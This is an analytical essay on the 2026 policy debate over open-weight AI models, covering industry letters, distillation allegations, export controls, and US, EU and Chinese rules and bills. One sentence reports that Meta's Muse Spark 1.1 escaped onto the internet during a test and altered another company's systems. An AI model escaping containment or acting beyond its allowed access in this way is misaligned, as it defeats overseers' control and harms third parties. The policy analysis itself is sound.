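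Before the weights were released, the industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia's copy lists the 25 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Willison put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put it above 270 a day later. Later signatories included Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

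The signatories argued that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models cheaply, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders who can examine a model will find and fix more of its problems. They drew this argument from cybersecurity and open-source software. The letter does not mention biology, where nobody can fix a weakness by sending out an update.

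Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning US businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

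Two of these measures mainly address Amodei's greatest worry, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for war or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. Only the testing proposal directly targets misuse in biology and hacking. It would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons would threaten it too.

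Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. But he doubted that its claim about defenders would hold in biology, and he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models, signed the letter after first staying out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness", but showed that the country needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and getting the best tools to cybersecurity defenders. OpenAI had not explained how open releases would fit into that framework.

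Anthropic and OpenAI differ more clearly over state law. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the results, and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. The International Center for Law & Economics disputes this, saying he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, open releases might slow the race between leading developers by making it less profitable, even as they narrow the leaders' advantage. So far, there is little sign that these developers are short of money. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, more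 than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026).

### Commercial interests and regulatory capture

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position on open weights. The table lists the main arguments alongside what each party could gain or lose.

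| Party | Argument | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves | Sells chips, so every additional model creates demand |
| Companies that use open models | Open weights cut costs and prevent dependence on one supplier | Pay less for AI |
| OpenAI | Open models have a place within a national framework | Sells mostly closed models but also publishes gpt-oss |
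| Anthropic | Governments should test capable models, whether open or closed | Sells closed models and could lose customers to cheap open ones |
| Moonshot | More organisations can inspect their software | Sells access to its models and requires large hosting businesses to negotiate an agreement |
| Academic researchers | They need models they can modify and study | Depend on free access for their work |

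Some users had a direct stake in Washington's decision. Two House committees questioned DoorDash, which signed the letter, and two other companies about American firms' use of Chinese models. Researchers also feared losing access to Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing them all would be a "big problem for doing research". American open models could replace some of the Chinese ones, but not in studies of how Chinese models behave.

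David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made the most prominent accusation of regulatory capture. He argued that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that only it could easily meet, and that a federal AI agency would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted developers below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models.

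Such exemptions matter because testing has fixed costs. If a compulsory evaluation cost $5 million, that would be less than 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but 10% for a start-up earning $50 million. Exempting small companies would remove most of this disadvantage, but it would also exempt a small team that fine-tunes someone else's model into a dangerous one. A rule based on what the model can do would cover that team, although developers would need an inexpensive first test to find out whether the rule applied.

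Even a well-designed test would help Anthropic commercially if open models failed it more often than closed ones. They probably would, because a realistic test of an open model has to assume that attackers will remove its safeguards. That commercial advantage is a reason to have someone independent run the test.

### The distillation allegations

Developers commonly distill their own models. US officials and closed developers object to companies that collect a rival's outputs secretly or in breach of its terms. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party stated that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect rivals' outputs this way. They attributed the finding to federal investigations.

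That evidence concerns how companies collected outputs, and it is much harder to show how much those outputs improved a particular model. The committees wrote that "much" of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models, but the researchers who found signs of copied reasoning in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 called their evidence inconclusive. GLM-5.3's later improvement at writing exploits came with practice in controlled environments, so distillation can't easily account for all of the progress in Chinese models' hacking ability.

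The open letter defended distillation as a long-standing technique and asked governments to address unlawful copying with narrow legal measures. Other supporters of open models fear that officials who treat distillation as theft will also restrict independently developed models. Critics also think Anthropic is in a poor position to complain about copying. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that the company settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Anthropic's complaint may be hypocritical, but that doesn't affect whether Chinese companies copied Claude.

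Anthropic introduced stronger technical measures against extraction in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, separated its older models from newer models' reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk extraction. Anthropic said these steps had reduced the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

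These measures may help settle the argument. If Chinese developers depended heavily on Claude's reasoning, their next models should fall further behind, unless they can collect similar material from a less protected company. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month, so it is too early to serve as a test.

### What the US government has done

Federal policy has restricted closed models more abruptly than open ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for nearly three weeks. The White House had pointed to a security vulnerability, but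 Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

The same order could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already public. The episode supports both sides of the dispute, because a government that discovers a serious danger can stop a closed model quickly, but customers can lose access overnight for reasons they cannot examine. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government, partly because of the June order, began assessing what losing access to American models would cost.

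Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Officials presented the detailed framework to companies in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. A day later, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open models. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

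If the exclusion still stands, it gives developers a reason to publish weights. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers thought it could benefit companies trying to catch up. A 30-day delay is about a third of the 93-day lead that closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from review because its weights are public.

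A newer arrangement includes some publishers of open weights. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. No Chinese developer is part of the agreement.

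The government had not put Moonshot on the Entity List by mid-October, and Zhou found no broad ban on Chinese open models. Z.ai was already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, but still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Sharma points out that Congress has restricted Chinese models only through the government's own purchasing. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

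### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act gives open-source general-purpose models a partial exemption. Their developers need not prepare the usual technical documents for regulators and companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

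A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Zhou reports that Beam, an open model from the American start-up Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. By this estimate, it would reach the European limit after training on about 72 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a 2025 model, on about 36 trillion. Many useful open models could therefore stay below the limit, though the formula leaves out the computing used for reinforcement learning.

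Distillation makes the limit less reliable, because developers can use it to build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first. Some open-weight models also don't qualify for the open-source exemption, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify because of its clause on large hosting businesses.

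The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well, and the new model must score no higher on relevant tests and have no other difference likely to raise the risk. This is stricter than a rule that permits any small increase in risk, which would let each model in a series be slightly more dangerous than the last. A developer could hardly use a closed model as the reference for an open one, since publishing the weights removes most of the safeguards.

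California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European limit, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law makes no exception for open weights, but it doesn't give the state power to block a release. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't avoid the definition by showing that another company's model gives the same answer.

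New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It takes much the same approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original version would have prohibited a release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that prohibition, so the final law relies on disclosure.

### Chinese rules and guidance

China regulates public AI services more closely than the publication of weights. Under measures in force since 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to people in mainland China, so they do little to stop a release on a foreign hosting site.

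In 2025, Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies updated a national AI safety framework that comes closer to the concerns about open weights. It warns about access to knowledge of biological and other weapons, and about faults in open models spreading to products built on them. However, both this framework and the one by Concordia AI and Z.ai are guidance.

The Chinese government also wants its companies' models to spread. The House committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But Sharma reports that Beijing has considered export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. With such controls, Beijing could stop future Chinese releases much more effectively than Washington can, whether for safety or commercial advantage.

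### Bills before Congress

Early drafts in 2026 combined new duties for developers with limits on state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the strongest proposals would let states keep stricter rules. The table includes earlier proposals described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the purchasing rules that Zhou describes.

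| Proposal | Main provisions | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Requirements for developers of frontier models | Would depend on which developers it covered |
| Senate draft, September | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws | Could stop a release before publication |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Published safety frameworks, independent checks and power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Could stop a release before publication |
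| MONITOR Act | Approval before any advanced model's release | Could stop or delay publication |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government testers inside companies, safety standards, power to block and liability | Could stop publication and make some harm costly |
| China FIREWALL Act | No federal use or purchase of Chinese models, or of software that relies on them | Reduces government demand |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | No Pentagon use of listed Chinese developers' models or models derived from them | Reduces military demand |

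The powers that Hashim and colleagues describe in the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills apply whether or not a developer plans to publish the weights. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would select developers using thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. A regulator could raise those thresholds as training became more expensive. This would exempt small companies, but it could also exempt the publisher of a dangerous model made cheaply through distillation or fine-tuning.

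Timing is another weakness. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Recently, the best open models have taken about four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking. If that continues, attackers could download models that hack as well as today's best closed ones long before the ordinary rules took effect.

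American courts might also limit a licensing law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

### What each measure could achieve

These measures address different causes of harm, and support for one is often a poor argument for another. In the table, "abroad" means outside the territory of the government making the rule.

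| Measure | Cause of harm it addresses | Could it reach a developer abroad? | Could it reach a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Mainly dependence on foreign suppliers; misuse if it also closes hosting services | It can take away customers but cannot stop publication | Lawful users would have to stop; attackers could continue |
| Testing before release | Models that give attackers new abilities, and developers that test too little under pressure | Only through market access or the developer's own government | No |
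| Staged release | Attackers getting an ability before defenders have prepared | Only if the developer or its government agrees | No |
| Chip controls | Foreign developers catching up quickly | Yes, if it cannot get enough chips elsewhere | No, though they may make a large model harder to run |
| Action against distillation | Developers catching up by copying | Partly, by blocking accounts and imposing sanctions | No |
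| Liability | Developers leaving others to bear the cost of harm | Rarely, unless it has assets or business in the country | It can reach an identifiable host or user |

MacCarthy makes the best case that a ban could reduce misuse. Many people would need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or an American cloud company to run them, and US law can reach both. A ban would be most effective for models like Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own equipment, and less effective for smaller models or against criminals who can use a foreign host. It would also take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the July break-in, and such a rule might have barred an American company from using it.

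Much of the political support for a ban has little to do with biology or hacking. The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to replace for about $5 billion. Sharma accepts that countries can become dependent on Chinese suppliers, but she notes that the owner of a downloaded model, unlike the owner of a radio mast, can keep running it whatever the supplier does. A ban on government purchases might limit that dependence but do almost nothing to stop a criminal who has a copy of a model from misusing it.

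The House report also says the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos Preview after five months. But that lag is only one month shorter than the assumed one, and the greater change is in what a model five months behind can now do.

Testing before release has the widest support of any measure among those who worry about misuse. Critics say it is pointless to test safeguards that attackers will remove. That is a good objection to testing only the version a developer plans to publish, but a regulator could instead require developers to test a copy with its refusals removed and its skills improved, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers would have to keep the weights private if that copy was too dangerous.

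A short review would work better for hacking than for biology, where laboratory trials take months. A 30-day biology review would have to rely on written tests and expert judgement. The government could compensate by requiring a larger margin of safety in biology or by starting its review earlier in development.

Neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act makes staged release a general requirement. A licence under the MONITOR Act might require it, and the length of the stage should then depend on what defenders need to do.

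Chip controls act earlier by making it harder for foreign developers to train strong models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, explains that a US rule of January 2025 controlled chips and certain closed weights but exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule a few months later. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on renting advanced chips through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that use such chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

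Chinese developers came within months of the frontier despite earlier controls. Amodei blames smuggling, indirect access and distillation, and the new rule targets one of these routes. If he is right, the gap should grow as companies use up the computing power they already have, which would give defenders more time to prepare for each new ability. But the controls apply whether a developer would publish a dangerous model or a harmless one, and they don't restrict American open models.

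Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send users around the world to Chinese models instead. This is a strong objection to banning harmless American models, but a weaker one to a narrow rule for dangerous models, because most governments and businesses that want a cheap model do not need one that can break into networks.

Liability would give developers a reason to take precautions no regulator had thought of. The SAFE AI Act would make them pay for unintended actions their models take against other people. This rule suits incidents like the Hugging Face breach better than it suits deliberate misuse, where the attacker intended the harm and may have removed the safeguards. A duty of care could also cover foreseeable misuse, but a court would have difficulty making a foreign developer pay.

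An agreement between governments may be the only practical way to require that foreign developers' models be tested before their weights become public. MacCarthy suggests that the United States make safety testing a condition of entering its market, which would give it something to offer in talks with China. Writing in August, MacCarthy thought the AI safety talks the two countries were due to begin in September would be a good place to start.
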